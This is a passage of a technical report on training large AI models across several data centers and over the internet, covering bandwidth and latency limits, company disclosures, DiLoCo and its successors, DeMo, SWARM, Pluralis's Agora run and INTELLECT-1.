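# Training large AI models across several data centers and over the internet

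## Why training needs fast links, and how large companies connect several sites

Training a large AI model is a single computation that runs on thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), chiefly from NVIDIA, but Google uses its own tensor processing units (TPUs). The chips exchange data at every step, often every few seconds, so developers have usually put them all in one building or on one campus. In multi-datacenter training, one organization instead spreads a training run over several distant sites it controls, generally connected by dedicated optical fiber. In decentralized training, independent parties contribute machines to one run, usually over the ordinary internet. The two approaches share some mathematics, but a company that owns its sites can have links thousands of times faster than a volunteer's, and it can trust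 its own machines.

### What the machines exchange

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers. In one training step, the machines run a batch of text forward through the layers and measure how badly the model predicted each next token (a word or piece of a word). They then work backward through the layers to calculate how a small change to each parameter would alter the error. The resulting list, with one number per parameter, is called the gradient. The training program uses it to shift every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error. A large run can repeat this step more than a million times.

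Data parallelism is the simplest way to split the work. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch. The groups compute different gradients because they process different text, so they must average those gradients before each update to keep their copies identical. They do this with an all-reduce, an operation that combines numbers from every machine and gives each machine the same sum or average.

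Pipeline parallelism divides the model instead. One machine holds the first layers, the next holds the following ones, and they pass intermediate results forward and error signals back. Each transfer is smaller than a full gradient, but there are many in each step, and a machine sits idle if its input is late. Tensor parallelism splits single matrix multiplications among chips. The chips must exchange data within every layer, so engineers use it only among chips that are close together.

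Ordinary training is synchronous, so no machine starts the next step until the all-reduce has finished. All the machines therefore have to wait for the slowest one, as Microsoft notes of its own clusters, and time spent waiting on the network makes every step longer.

At 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter, the gradient of a model with 10 billion parameters comes to 20 gigabytes, or 160 gigabits, at every step. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) gave 400 gigabits per second (Gbps) as the typical top speed per GPU inside a data center. A link that fast carries the gradient in 0.4 seconds, while a 1 Gbps connection, of the kind a household might have, needs 160 seconds. Both times are for one direction only and leave out the extra traffic of an all-reduce, which can nearly double the amount each machine sends. If the computing part of a step takes 5 seconds, the slow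 link leaves the chips idle 97% of the time, and over 100,000 such steps, transmission alone would take half a year. The research group Epoch AI calculates in *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* that a business internet connection of 10 Gbps with a delay of 100 milliseconds can pass on a gradient within a second only if the model has at most about 560 million parameters.

A company can buy more bandwidth, the amount of data a link carries per second, but it cannot reduce latency, the time a signal takes to arrive, below a limit set by the speed of light in glass fiber. Light travels through fiber at about 208,000 km per second, so Patel and colleagues calculate that a round trip between the east and west coasts of the United States takes at least 43 milliseconds, before equipment adds any delay. That matters little for one all-reduce every few seconds, but it would make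 training far too slow with tensor parallelism, which exchanges data inside every layer.

Engineers therefore match the type of parallelism to the distance and reduce the data sent over the long links. NVIDIA's training software reduces this data with a hierarchical all-reduce. The chips at each site first sum their gradients, so that each chip holds one slice of the site's total. Chips at different sites then exchange only the matching slices. Finally, the chips at each site share the finished slices with each other. A site with a hundred copies of the model sends one combined gradient over the long link instead of a hundred.

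### Why companies want several sites

Electricity is the main reason for accepting these complications. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, an account of two new data centers, the company cites the availability of land and power to explain why it built them so far apart. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 GPUs in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 across several, according to Li, Golden and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleAcross Explorer*, a study by researchers at Meta and Harvard. They expect the next models to require millions of GPUs, and they write that power demand in the gigawatts, together with the limits of the grid, compels the company to spread over distant regions. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.)

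Epoch AI reports that in the United States, requests to connect a load of 200 megawatts or more take over 55 months to process. Utilities hesitate to build transmission lines for one very large customer, because AI demand might fall or the customer might go bankrupt. They could more easily find new buyers for several smaller loads. Even the highest-capacity American transmission corridors carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances. Many power plants stand idle outside peak hours, each with a few hundred megawatts to spare. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the grid has 76 gigawatts of spare capacity, provided that data centers cut back their power use for 22 hours a year.

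Permitting is a less clear-cut reason to use several sites, because delays can hold up a giant campus, but a network of sites needs approvals from many more authorities, including for the fiber between them. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, gave another reason in 2023, telling the trade publication DCD that Google distributes training partly so that a power failure at one site does not end the run.

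### A forecast from 2024 and what companies have disclosed since

In September 2024, Patel and his co-authors at SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip and data center industries, published the most detailed public account of where this was heading. It combined observations of construction with inferences about plans. They described two Google regions. The first has three sites about 15 miles from one another around Council Bluffs, Iowa, and Omaha, Nebraska, and a fourth about 50 miles away in Lincoln. They predicted that these four sites would form a gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026, and that three campuses in the second region, around Columbus, Ohio, would reach a gigawatt by the end of 2025. They added that Google could connect the two regions to train a single model. They also wrote that Microsoft and its partner OpenAI had a more ambitious plan to link very large campuses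 and train across the whole country.

The best-known figure about the fiber comes from an interview Patel gave the following month. Windows Central's *A researcher claims Microsoft and OpenAI may have cracked multi-datacenter distributed training* quotes him as saying that Microsoft had signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion, that permits showed digging between certain data centers, and that the companies were trying to connect at least five large sites. Patel was reasoning from the companies' conduct rather than from any announcement about training. The contracts and digging are decent evidence that the companies intended to connect the sites, but they do little to show that anyone had solved the problem of training across them.

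Patel and colleagues argued that synchronous training was near its limit. One chip that runs 10% slow delays the whole run by 10%, and one failed GPU can force 100,000 others to restart from the last saved copy. They expected companies to synchronize in tiers, with buildings on a campus exchanging updates often, campuses in a region less often, and distant regions least of all. They also saw a shift under way to asynchronous training, in which each copy of the model sends updates to a central store without waiting for the others. Google had trained models this way in 2012, but the industry later gave it up because newer models did not learn reliably under it. Patel and colleagues thought OpenAI would solve that problem. They assumed links of about 5 petabits per second (Pbps, a million Gbps) within a region and 1 Pbps between regions. A model of 100 trillion parameters, stored at 4 bytes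 each, would take 0.64 seconds to send within a region and 3.2 seconds between regions.

Google had trained across sites before the forecast, and it has continued. *Gemini* (2023) reports that Gemini Ultra was trained synchronously in multiple data centers, with data parallelism between "superpods" of 4,096 TPUs and other forms of parallelism inside them. Goodput, the share of allocated machine time that goes into useful training steps, rose to 97%, from 85% for earlier runs. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) again reports synchronous data parallelism, now over several pods of 8,960 chips in multiple data centers. The chips spent 93.4% of the time computing. Hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour, but the system continued with fewer chips after losing only tens of seconds, instead of waiting ten minutes or more as it would have before. This answers part of the case against synchronous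 training, since a single failure no longer stops the whole run for long. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026), a retrospective, compares the 93% with the first Gemini's 97%. The Gemini Team attributed the lost time to reconfiguring after failures and to rare cases where the reconfiguration itself failed, so the drop is not evidence that distance slowed training.

It is unclear how far apart Google's buildings were. Kurian would not tell DCD how many locations took part in the first Gemini run. For Gemini 2.5, Epoch AI infers from the likely size of the computation that 2 to 20 pods would have been enough, probably in two to four nearby buildings, perhaps all on one campus in Ohio. If so, Google has shown that ordinary training works across buildings, but the forecast gigawatt run across a whole region remains unconfirmed.

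OpenAI has disclosed less. Amin Tootoonchian, its chief system architect, said that no single cluster had enough compute for GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025, so the company "had to go to multicluster training". *GPT 4.5*, a page of annotated quotations, reproduces the remark. He did not say how far apart the clusters were, and clusters can be on the same campus, so his remark does not confirm that OpenAI trained the model across the country.

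Microsoft has built much of what SemiAnalysis predicted. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) announced in November 2025 that the company's new Fairwater data center in Atlanta was connected to the first Fairwater site, in Wisconsin, through a dedicated optical network. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* puts the distance at roughly 700 miles. Microsoft says the network has 120,000 miles of fiber, some of it new and some bought years earlier and repurposed. Such figures usually count every strand in a cable, so the routes are much shorter. A Microsoft manager described a network of sites supporting one job, but the announcements only describe what the system can do and don't name any model that Microsoft or OpenAI trained across the two states. In Microsoft's own account, Mark Russinovich, the technology chief of its cloud business, said of training across regions that "nobody's really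 run into that problem yet", because no one else had reached Microsoft's scale. This is hard to reconcile with the claim, a year earlier, that Microsoft had already solved the problem. The Wisconsin site was also unfinished at the time. WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026) reported the completion of the first building there in June 2026, with a second due in 2028.

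In the clearest public test over a long distance, NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 GPUs in Chicago, and then on the same number split evenly between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. The split run kept over 96% of the single-site speed and used 49% of the chips' theoretical capacity, down from 51%. The measured round trip between the sites was 21 milliseconds, about twice as long as light would need in a straight fiber. The software hid most of the delay by sending gradients in chunks while the chips were still computing. The test is good evidence that distance alone does not rule out synchronous training, but weaker evidence about frontier runs, which use over thirty times as many chips and so are more exposed to slow machines and failures.

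Disclosures from 2026 support the forecast on construction but do not show the predicted turn to asynchronous training. At Meta, Li and colleagues describe synchronous runs on 100,000 GPUs, with data parallelism between buildings and pipeline parallelism between zones of one building. Only 11.3% of the traffic passes between buildings. For longer distances, they tested new arrangements on real hardware, using spools of up to 500 km of fiber to imitate remote sites. They considered only "lossless" methods, which leave the training mathematics unchanged, to avoid complicating model developers' work. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Sur et al., 2026), from OpenAI and Microsoft, presents a network protocol for synchronous training that the companies have used in their largest clusters for their latest frontier models. Companies may also use looser coordination between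 clusters, but they publish little about such methods. Google, for example, has developed DiLoCo and Decoupled DiLoCo, which synchronize far less often.

Suppliers are preparing for more such construction. In November, Shilov (2026) reported in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that Google and the network equipment makers Cisco and Marvell are working on "scale-across" networks, the industry's term for links that join data centers into one cluster.

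### Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design

In its article on power, Epoch AI worked through a hypothetical case of how far ordinary synchronous training could stretch if money and permits allowed. The cluster would draw 10 gigawatts, enough for about 3.7 million GPUs, from 23 sites beside existing gas power plants in the eastern United States. Each plant has roughly 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and 4,800 km of fiber would join the sites in a ring. The article calls this arrangement "decentralized", but this report counts it as multi-datacenter training because one company would control every site.

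Over 100 days the cluster would perform about 5 × 10²⁸ arithmetic operations, a hundred times as many as the largest training run at the time of writing. Epoch AI assumes the cluster trains a model with 72 trillion parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens. The whole design depends on how long one step lasts, because the sites must synchronize once per step. Larger batches mean fewer and longer steps, but past a "critical batch size" additional text hardly improves the gradient. Extrapolating from published experiments, Epoch AI puts that limit at 1.1 billion tokens. At that batch size the run would need about 1.8 million steps, or 4.8 seconds per step over 100 days.

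The sites must also synchronize their gradients at each step. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient is about 1.15 petabits, and data parallelism with a two-way ring all-reduce sends roughly that amount in each direction between neighboring sites. Links of 6 Pbps carry it in about 190 milliseconds, and the trip along 4,800 km of fiber adds 24 milliseconds, for a total of about 220 milliseconds, allowing for rounding. This is under 5% of the step. Even if the chips sat idle during every exchange, a 100-day run would take at most 5 days longer, and in practice much of the exchange could overlap with computing. If real cable routes doubled the fiber delay, as in NVIDIA's test, the exchange would still take only about 5% of a step.

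A 6 Pbps link has 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Digging and laying the fiber would cost about $290 million, and the switches would cost $120 million. The total of $410 million is less than 1% of the $90 billion needed to build the data centers, which doesn't include another $150 billion for the server racks.

Epoch AI's design assumes a batch size extrapolated well beyond any that developers have reported. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model with batches of at most 63 million tokens. With batches of that size, a step on Epoch AI's cluster would last less than 0.3 seconds, and a 220-millisecond exchange would nearly double the training time unless it overlapped with computing. The choice of data parallelism is also open to question. The imagined model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters (here 4 trillion) for any one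 token, but the sites must exchange gradients for all 72 trillion. Li and colleagues found that as such models gain experts, placing the pipeline between buildings works better. However, Epoch AI deliberately picked a hard case. In practice, a company would spend much of this computing power on generating synthetic data and on reinforcement learning (training on the model's own scored attempts at tasks), which are easier to spread across sites.

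Epoch AI nevertheless expects companies to prefer single campuses where they can get them. Long links add points of failure, and a scattered cluster makes it harder to schedule work and save the state of a run. Each site has its own regulators, and skilled workers and materials may be scarce in some places. Training methods could also change. Any method that works across distant sites will work on one campus, but a new method that needs more communication might work only on a single campus, and a company with scattered chips could not use it. Crusoe, a data center developer, says its planned 1.8-gigawatt site in Wyoming can grow to 10 gigawatts, which would remove the need for such a network. Epoch AI guesses that companies will build single sites of up to about a gigawatt, and for clusters above 10 gigawatts will link sites of hundreds of megawatts to a few gigawatts each.

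## Exchanging less data: DiLoCo, its successors and DeMo

Developers who lack the fiber that Epoch AI's design assumes have to change the training method. With some methods, the machines exchange updates less often, while with others they still exchange at every step but send only a small part of the update. Either change affects the final model, so developers have to weigh the bandwidth saved against any extra computing power needed to reach the same quality.

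### How DiLoCo works

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, is the best-known way of exchanging updates less often. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed it for groups of chips that have fast links inside each group and slow links between groups. Each group acts as one worker, and training proceeds in rounds:

1. Every worker starts from the same copy of the model.
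2. Each worker trains its copy alone for H inner steps, on its own share of the text. It uses AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, which scales each parameter's change by a running record of that parameter's recent gradients.
3. Each worker subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The difference is its outer gradient, and the workers average these with an all-reduce.
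4. An outer optimizer uses the average to update the shared starting copy. Every worker receives the result and begins the next round.

Write θ for the shared parameters at the start of a round, θᵢ for the parameters of worker i after its H inner steps, and k for the number of workers. The average outer gradient is

Δ = (1/k) × [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θₖ)]

and the outer step, which uses a rule known as Nesterov momentum, is

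v ← 0.9v + Δ, then θ ← θ − 0.7(Δ + 0.9v).

Here v is a running total of outer gradients in which older ones shrink by 10% per round. It makes the model move faster in directions where the workers keep making progress. If Δ were the same in every round, v would settle at 10Δ, and each outer step would be seven times the workers' average movement.

Without momentum, and with an outer learning rate of 1 instead of 0.7, the outer step replaces θ with the average of the workers' parameters. This is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues published in 2017 for training on data that stays on many separate devices. A later generalization, FedOpt, allowed other outer optimizers. DiLoCo is a version of FedOpt with AdamW as the inner optimizer, Nesterov momentum in the outer one, and much longer rounds. In most earlier work, the workers synchronized at least every 20 steps, whereas Douillard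 and his co-authors settled on every 500. With H = 1 and plain gradient descent as the inner optimizer, DiLoCo becomes ordinary data parallelism.

The theory behind the outer step is weak. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) points out that the outer gradient is generally not the gradient of any function, so the evidence for DiLoCo is experimental.

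An outer gradient is as large as an ordinary one at the same precision, so the 10-billion-parameter model in the earlier example still needs 160 seconds for each exchange over a 1 Gbps link. With H = 500, this averages 0.32 seconds per step. If each step takes 5 seconds, the workers train for about 42 minutes and then wait 160 seconds, so they are idle 6% of the time instead of 97%. Over 100,000 steps, transmission takes about nine hours instead of half a year.

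### What DiLoCo costs in computing power

In their main test, Douillard and colleagues trained a model with 150 million parameters on web text, first in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps and then with eight workers for another 64,000, with H = 500. They measured the result by perplexity. A perplexity of 15 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely ones.

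DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02. Synchronous data parallelism, with the same number of steps and the same compute, reached 15.30 and required 500 times as much communication. A single machine that made eight times as many updates in sequence did best, at 14.72, but took eight times as long. DiLoCo also worked well when each worker received a different kind of text. Synchronizing every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

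These comparisons do not show how much computing power DiLoCo wastes. The synchronous run used batches eight times the normal size, and the score of 14.72 shows that the same compute could do more in smaller batches. Measuring the waste would require knowing how much compute a well-tuned ordinary run needs to reach 15.02, which the training curves do not show. Eight workers use as much compute in 8,000 steps as one worker does in 64,000, but 8,000 steps after the switch to DiLoCo, the model had barely begun to recover from a temporary jump in error caused by the gradual restart of the learning rate. Another test in the same paper suggests that the waste may be considerable, because going from 8 workers to 64, with eight times the compute, only lowered perplexity from 15.02 to 14.96.

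Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann (2024), of Prime Intellect, a startup that organizes decentralized training, provided a better comparison in *OpenDiLoCo*. They repeated the experiment without the initial phase of ordinary training, and DiLoCo's advantage disappeared. It reached 13.73, against 13.68 for synchronous training. Halfway through the 88,000 steps, the eight-worker model was significantly worse than the synchronous one, and it caught up only at the end.

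They then trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on four workers. Synchronous training reached a perplexity of 10.52. At equal compute, DiLoCo reached 10.76 when the workers synchronized every 125 steps and 11.14 when they synchronized every 500. The conference version of *OpenDiLoCo* concludes in its abstract that DiLoCo is not necessarily a substitute for data parallelism, because it uses compute less efficiently over shorter runs.

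The same team also ran the 1.1-billion-parameter setup on machines in Canada, Finland, Texas and Delaware, over connections of 127 to 935 megabits per second. The workers trained independently for about 67 minutes between exchanges, and each exchange took 5 minutes, or 6.9% of the total time. This run used the 500-step setting, which had given the worse perplexity. With 125 steps between exchanges, the same 5 minutes would have taken about 23% of the time. The team also found that sending outer gradients at 16 bits instead of 32, which halves the data, made no noticeable difference.

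Charles and colleagues, at Google, measured the effect on model quality much more systematically. They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with one, two, four and eight workers, and tuned the main settings for each combination. Every model received 20 tokens of text per parameter regardless of the number of workers, so the comparisons are at equal compute. They then used trends fitted to these results to choose settings for models of 4 and 10 billion parameters. The table gives the change in loss, the logarithm of perplexity, relative to ordinary data parallelism.

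| Parameters | 2 workers | 4 workers | 8 workers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 million | +0.5% | +1.5% | +3.1% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

The penalty shrinks as models grow, and with two workers it becomes a small gain. With four workers, however, it stopped shrinking between 2.4 billion parameters, where it was 0.26%, and 10 billion, where it was 0.29%. The smaller model's settings were tuned and the larger model's were predicted, which may explain the difference. Still, the results give no strong reason to expect the penalty to vanish at the scale of frontier models.

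Small differences in loss can represent a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites these results for its estimate that going from one worker to eight is equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. Judging by the published figures, this estimate is reasonable for the range of model sizes as a whole and somewhat pessimistic for the largest models tested with eight workers. In the fitted formula, loss is proportional to N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116), where N is the number of parameters and M the number of workers. Eight workers therefore raise the loss by a factor of 8^0.0116, or 1.024. To make up for that, a developer would need a model 1.28 times as large, trained on 1.28 times as much text, which takes about 1.6 times the compute. The measured losses give a factor of 1.5 at 550 million parameters but only about 1.35 at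 2.4 billion.

The baseline also matters, because DiLoCo with a single worker performs slightly better than ordinary training, thanks to its periodic momentum step, though it saves no communication. At 2.4 billion parameters, DiLoCo with eight workers needs about 1.25 times as much compute as ordinary data parallelism. The same conversion, applied roughly to the 1.1-billion-parameter *OpenDiLoCo* test, gives about 1.2 times as much when workers synchronize every 125 steps and 1.7 times when they synchronize every 500.

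All the scaling results in the table used H = 30, which means synchronizing far more often than in the original paper. In separate tests with H up to 300, loss rose as rounds got longer, though less so for larger models. The 500-fold saving in communication and the 1.35 figure therefore come from different settings.

Epoch AI also extends its estimate to 10,000 workers, which would need about six times the compute of centralized training. This figure is very sensitive to the assumed increase in compute each time the number of workers grows eightfold. A factor of 1.35 gives about 4 times the compute of centralized training, and a factor of 1.6 gives about 8. Even this range is a guess, because no experiment in the scaling study used more than eight workers.

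DiLoCo can train a model faster, even if it uses more computation in total. Charles and his co-authors found that it tolerates larger batches than ordinary training does, and that the best batch size grows with the number of workers. A developer can therefore use more chips at once and finish in fewer steps.

### Streaming DiLoCo: spreading out the exchange

DiLoCo sends far less data in total, but in bursts. Every worker transmits all its parameters at once and then waits, so a slow link still leaves chips idle at the end of each round. Charles and colleagues simulated training a 405-billion-parameter model. Keeping the chips busy half the time required 126.5 Gbps with data parallelism and 2 Gbps with DiLoCo at H = 100. Keeping them busy 95% of the time required 324 and 34 Gbps, a much smaller proportional saving.

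Streaming DiLoCo, which Douillard, Donchev and others introduced in 2025 in *Towards a Distributed Free Lunch*, makes three changes to DiLoCo. Workers divide the parameters into fragments and synchronize them in turn, so they still exchange each fragment every H steps, but the link never carries the whole model at once. They also continue training while a fragment is in transit and apply the combined result a few steps later. The third change is to quantize the outer gradients to 4 bits per parameter. Together, these changes cut the required bandwidth by a factor of about 100 compared with data parallelism, and models with billions of parameters reach similar quality.

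At 4 bits per parameter, the outer gradient of the 10-billion-parameter model is 40 gigabits. If it were split into 24 equal fragments, each would take 1.7 seconds to cross a 1 Gbps link in one direction, which fits within a single 5-second step. The workers would hardly have to wait for the network, as long as they all ran at the same speed.

### Decoupled DiLoCo: removing the wait for slow machines

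In a large cluster, the workers do not all run at the same speed, and some fail. Streaming DiLoCo still keeps them synchronized, so one broken worker can delay the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, April 2026) removed this dependence between workers.

Each worker in their system trains continuously, without waiting for the others. At every step it reports its progress to a central synchronizer, a program on ordinary processors that holds the shared parameters. When a fragment is due for an update, the synchronizer waits until a minimum number of workers, the quorum, have reported. It then collects the fragment from those workers, combines their changes, applies the outer step and sends back the result. That update excludes workers that have failed or fallen behind. A worker returning from a long failure copies the current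 state from a healthy one and rejoins.

The Google team set the quorum to one, so a single working group of chips could keep the run going. Because this alone would let the fastest worker dominate, the synchronizer adds a grace window, a short wait in which more workers can report. It estimates how long it has before the workers need the updated fragment and waits for only part of that time, so training does not slow down.

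A test with two generations of Google's TPUs, running at different speeds, shows why the grace window matters. When the synchronizer waited for all eight workers, goodput was 84% and the model averaged 54.4 on text benchmarks and 37.6 on vision benchmarks. With a quorum of one and no grace window, goodput rose to 100% but the scores fell to 51.4 and 25.7. Adding the grace window kept goodput at 100% and raised the scores to 55.3 and 37.0.

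The synchronizer also weights each worker's contribution by the number of tokens it has processed since the last update, multiplied by its tokens per step. Multiplying by tokens per step favors updates based on larger batches, on the assumption that they are more reliable. Suppose a healthy worker processes 24,000 tokens in 24 steps. A worker that was offline half the time processes 12,000 tokens in 12 steps and gets half the weight. A worker that lost half its chips also processes 12,000 tokens, but in 24 smaller steps, and gets a quarter of the weight.

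In the main experiment, the researchers trained a model with 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of text and images. They used real hardware, on the order of thousands of chips, but imposed failures generated by a simulation of much larger clusters. They assumed that each chip fails once a year on average, a rate they describe as aggressive. At that rate, a chip in a cluster of 1.2 million would fail about every 26 seconds.

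Under those conditions, Decoupled DiLoCo with eight workers had a simulated goodput of 88%. Data parallelism reached 58% if it could drop failed chips and continue, as Google's Gemini runs do, and 27% if it could not. At 150,000 chips, closer to the size of present clusters, the figures were 98%, 88% and 72%. In Decoupled DiLoCo, a failure stops only one worker, so eight workers sharing 1.2 million chips lose about as much time as a single synchronous run on 150,000.

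The benchmark scores come from models that the team actually trained. With failures simulated for 1.2 million chips, Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 69.8 on text and 58.6 on vision, compared with 69.7 and 59.4 for data parallelism. This is good evidence against a serious loss of quality, but it does not rule out the compute penalty in the scaling study. The vision average for data parallelism varied from 58.5 to 59.4 across runs with different simulated failures, so a modest loss of efficiency could go undetected. Each fragment also synchronized every 24 steps, so the test provides little evidence about rounds of 500 steps.

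The system can also use chips that are free only part of the time. In an experiment with a 2-billion-parameter model, Douillard, Rush and colleagues started with four workers and intermittently raised the number to 16 to simulate using spare capacity at night. This reduced training time by 38% with the same total compute, while data parallelism with the same extra chips reduced it by 20%.

Google has also tested the method across sites that were clearly far apart, whereas the buildings used for the Gemini runs may have been close together. The company's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), reports that the team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, with 2 to 5 Gbps of bandwidth between them. The run was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional synchronization. However, the announcement gives no benchmark scores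 for the model, which is small by frontier standards. Its bandwidth figures for eight data centers, 0.84 Gbps compared with 198 Gbps for data parallelism, come from a simulation.

### DeMo: sending only the largest changes

Nous Research, a company that develops decentralized training, designed DeMo (short for decoupled momentum) to still exchange data at every step but send less each time. Charles and colleagues class it with "sparse" methods, which send only some components of an update.

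Ordinary optimizers with momentum keep a running total of past gradients, much like v in DiLoCo's outer step, and every worker holds the same total. In DeMo, each worker keeps its own. At each step, a worker adds its new gradient to this total, picks out the largest components, and sends only those to the others. It then removes what it sent from the total. As Epoch AI describes it, the smaller changes accumulate until they are significant enough to send. A weak but steady signal is therefore sent eventually, while fluctuations in opposite directions largely cancel out before they use any bandwidth.

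To match the 0.32 seconds per step in the DiLoCo example, DeMo would have to reduce each exchange to one five-hundredth of the full gradient. That fraction has to include each component's position as well as its value, so that the receiving machines change the right numbers. Unlike DiLoCo's workers, DeMo's don't spend hundreds of steps training separate copies that drift apart. But they have to communicate at every step, so a slow or unreliable machine causes problems more often.

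Developers can also combine the two routes. SparseLoCo adds sparse updates and quantization to DiLoCo's long rounds, and MuLoCo does the same but uses Muon as the inner optimizer. Epoch AI calculates that cutting precision from 8 bits to 4 and sending only a quarter of the components would let a DiLoCo run train a model eight times as large over the same links. It expects some combinations to fail, because developers have not yet tried many of these techniques together or at large scale.

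## Training runs over the internet: from Hivemind to INTELLECT-2 and Psyche

DiLoCo and DeMo reduce the data that machines exchange, but a run on other people's machines has other problems besides slow links. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), an account of a run by the startup Pluralis Research, lists several. One contributor may have a gaming GPU on a home connection and another a server in a data center. Contributors also leave without warning, sometimes every few minutes. Standard training software fixes the list of machines at the start, so a single departure during an all-reduce stalls the job and then ends it. Contributors may also cheat, for example by sending made-up results to collect a payment. The early projects dealt mainly with unequal machines and departures, and later ones added defenses against cheating.

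### Hivemind and SWARM: finding machines and routing work

Hivemind, an open-source library for decentralized training, grew out of *Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts* (2020). In that paper, Ryabinin and Gusev proposed spreading the experts of a mixture-of-experts model over volunteers' machines.

Hivemind keeps track of participants without a central server by using a distributed hash table, a directory spread over the participating machines (peers). Each peer stores a small part of the directory and can find any other entry by querying a few peers. Each peer publishes which part of the model it holds and renews this entry regularly, so the entry of a peer that disappears soon expires. Peers also use the directory to form groups for averaging from whichever peers are available, then run an all-reduce within each group.

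*SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 2020 method worked only for certain model designs and needed links of at least 1 Gbps. Its method, SWARM, adapts pipeline parallelism to unreliable machines. In an ordinary pipeline, one slow machine holds up the rest and one failure stops the run. SWARM instead assigns each stage to a changing group of peers that all hold the same layers.

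Programs called trainers look up the current members of each group and send each small batch of text through one peer per stage. A trainer records how much time each peer has spent on earlier batches and picks the peer with the lowest total, so a peer that works twice as fast gets twice as many batches. If a peer does not respond, the trainer sends the batch to another member of the group. Once a group has accumulated enough gradients, its members average them and update their layers.

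Departures can still leave one stage short of machines, so every five minutes SWARM moves a peer from the least busy stage to the busiest, where it downloads that stage's layers. Ryabinin and colleagues simulated this with 32 hours of recorded arrivals and departures. Rebalancing kept the pipeline at 96% of the best achievable speed, compared with 83% without it. By the last hour, the pipeline without rebalancing had fallen to 45%.

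### Why wider models suit slow links

Pipeline parallelism seems a poor fit for the internet, because the machines exchange data many times in each step. Ryabinin and his co-authors argued that this matters less as models grow. Let h be the width of the model, meaning how many numbers represent each token as it passes between layers. For every token, a machine sends h numbers to the next stage. A standard layer has about 12h² parameters, and running a token forward through it takes about two operations per parameter. A machine that holds one layer therefore performs

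24h² ÷ h = 24h operations for each number it sends.

At a width of 4,096, that is about 400 million operations per token and 98,000 per number sent. At a width of 8,192, it is 1.6 billion operations per token and 197,000 per number sent. Doubling the width doubles the traffic but quadruples the computation, so a chip of the same speed needs only half the bandwidth. The researchers call this the square-cube law because, in their simplified model, the batch grows with the width, so traffic grows with the square of the width and computation with the cube. Data parallelism lacks this advantage because doubling the width also quadruples the size of the gradients.

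Their measurements support the argument. Over 500 Mbps links, GPUs were busy 32% of the time at a width of 4,096 and 82% at 12,288, the width of GPT-3. A round-trip latency of 100 milliseconds reduced these figures to 15% and 60%.

In SWARM's largest test, the team trained a language model for about four weeks on 400 cheap cloud GPUs that the provider could take back at any moment. The model learned about as well as one trained with ordinary data parallelism on 128 much faster GPUs. It had only 1.01 billion parameters, but it reused each layer 16 times and so needed as much computation as a 13-billion-parameter model. Reusing layers made training much less dependent on network speed. The cheap GPUs reached 92% of the speed they would have had with a perfect network, compared with 46% with ordinary layers.

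Pluralis later reduced the traffic itself. Compressing the data sent between layers is harder than compressing gradients, because each layer works on the output of the one before, so errors build up. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by restricting the model so that the numbers passing between stages stay in a small "subspace", where every list of numbers is a mixture of a few fixed patterns that both machines have. The sender transmits only the amount of each pattern, and the receiver rebuilds the full list. If 41 patterns are enough for a list of 4,096 numbers, the traffic falls by 99%. With this method, models with billions of parameters learned as well over 80 Mbps links as others did over 100 Gbps links.

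Pluralis combined this compression with SWARM-style routing in Agora, the system it used to train Pluralis-8B in 2026. The model has 8.6 billion parameters, divided into seven stages, and trained on 500 billion tokens over 40 days. The 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer GPUs, joined 669 times and left 607 times. Machines holding the same stage averaged their parameters in the background, only a small fraction at a time. The network processed 63% as many tokens as a centralized cluster with the same computing power would have, and the model learned almost as well. This run is much better evidence than the SWARM test was that pipeline parallelism can work on household machines.

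Pluralis kept some central control. A single program checked each contributor's software before admitting their machine, and assigned each admitted machine to a stage that needed more machines.

### INTELLECT-1: DiLoCo on three continents

Prime Intellect used data parallelism, so every contributor needed a server that could hold the whole model. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes training a 10-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens in 42 days. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which gives a total of 6 × 10²² FLOP (arithmetic operations). Thirty providers contributed servers with eight H100 GPUs each, and up to 14 of these servers, in North America, Europe and Asia, ran at the same time.

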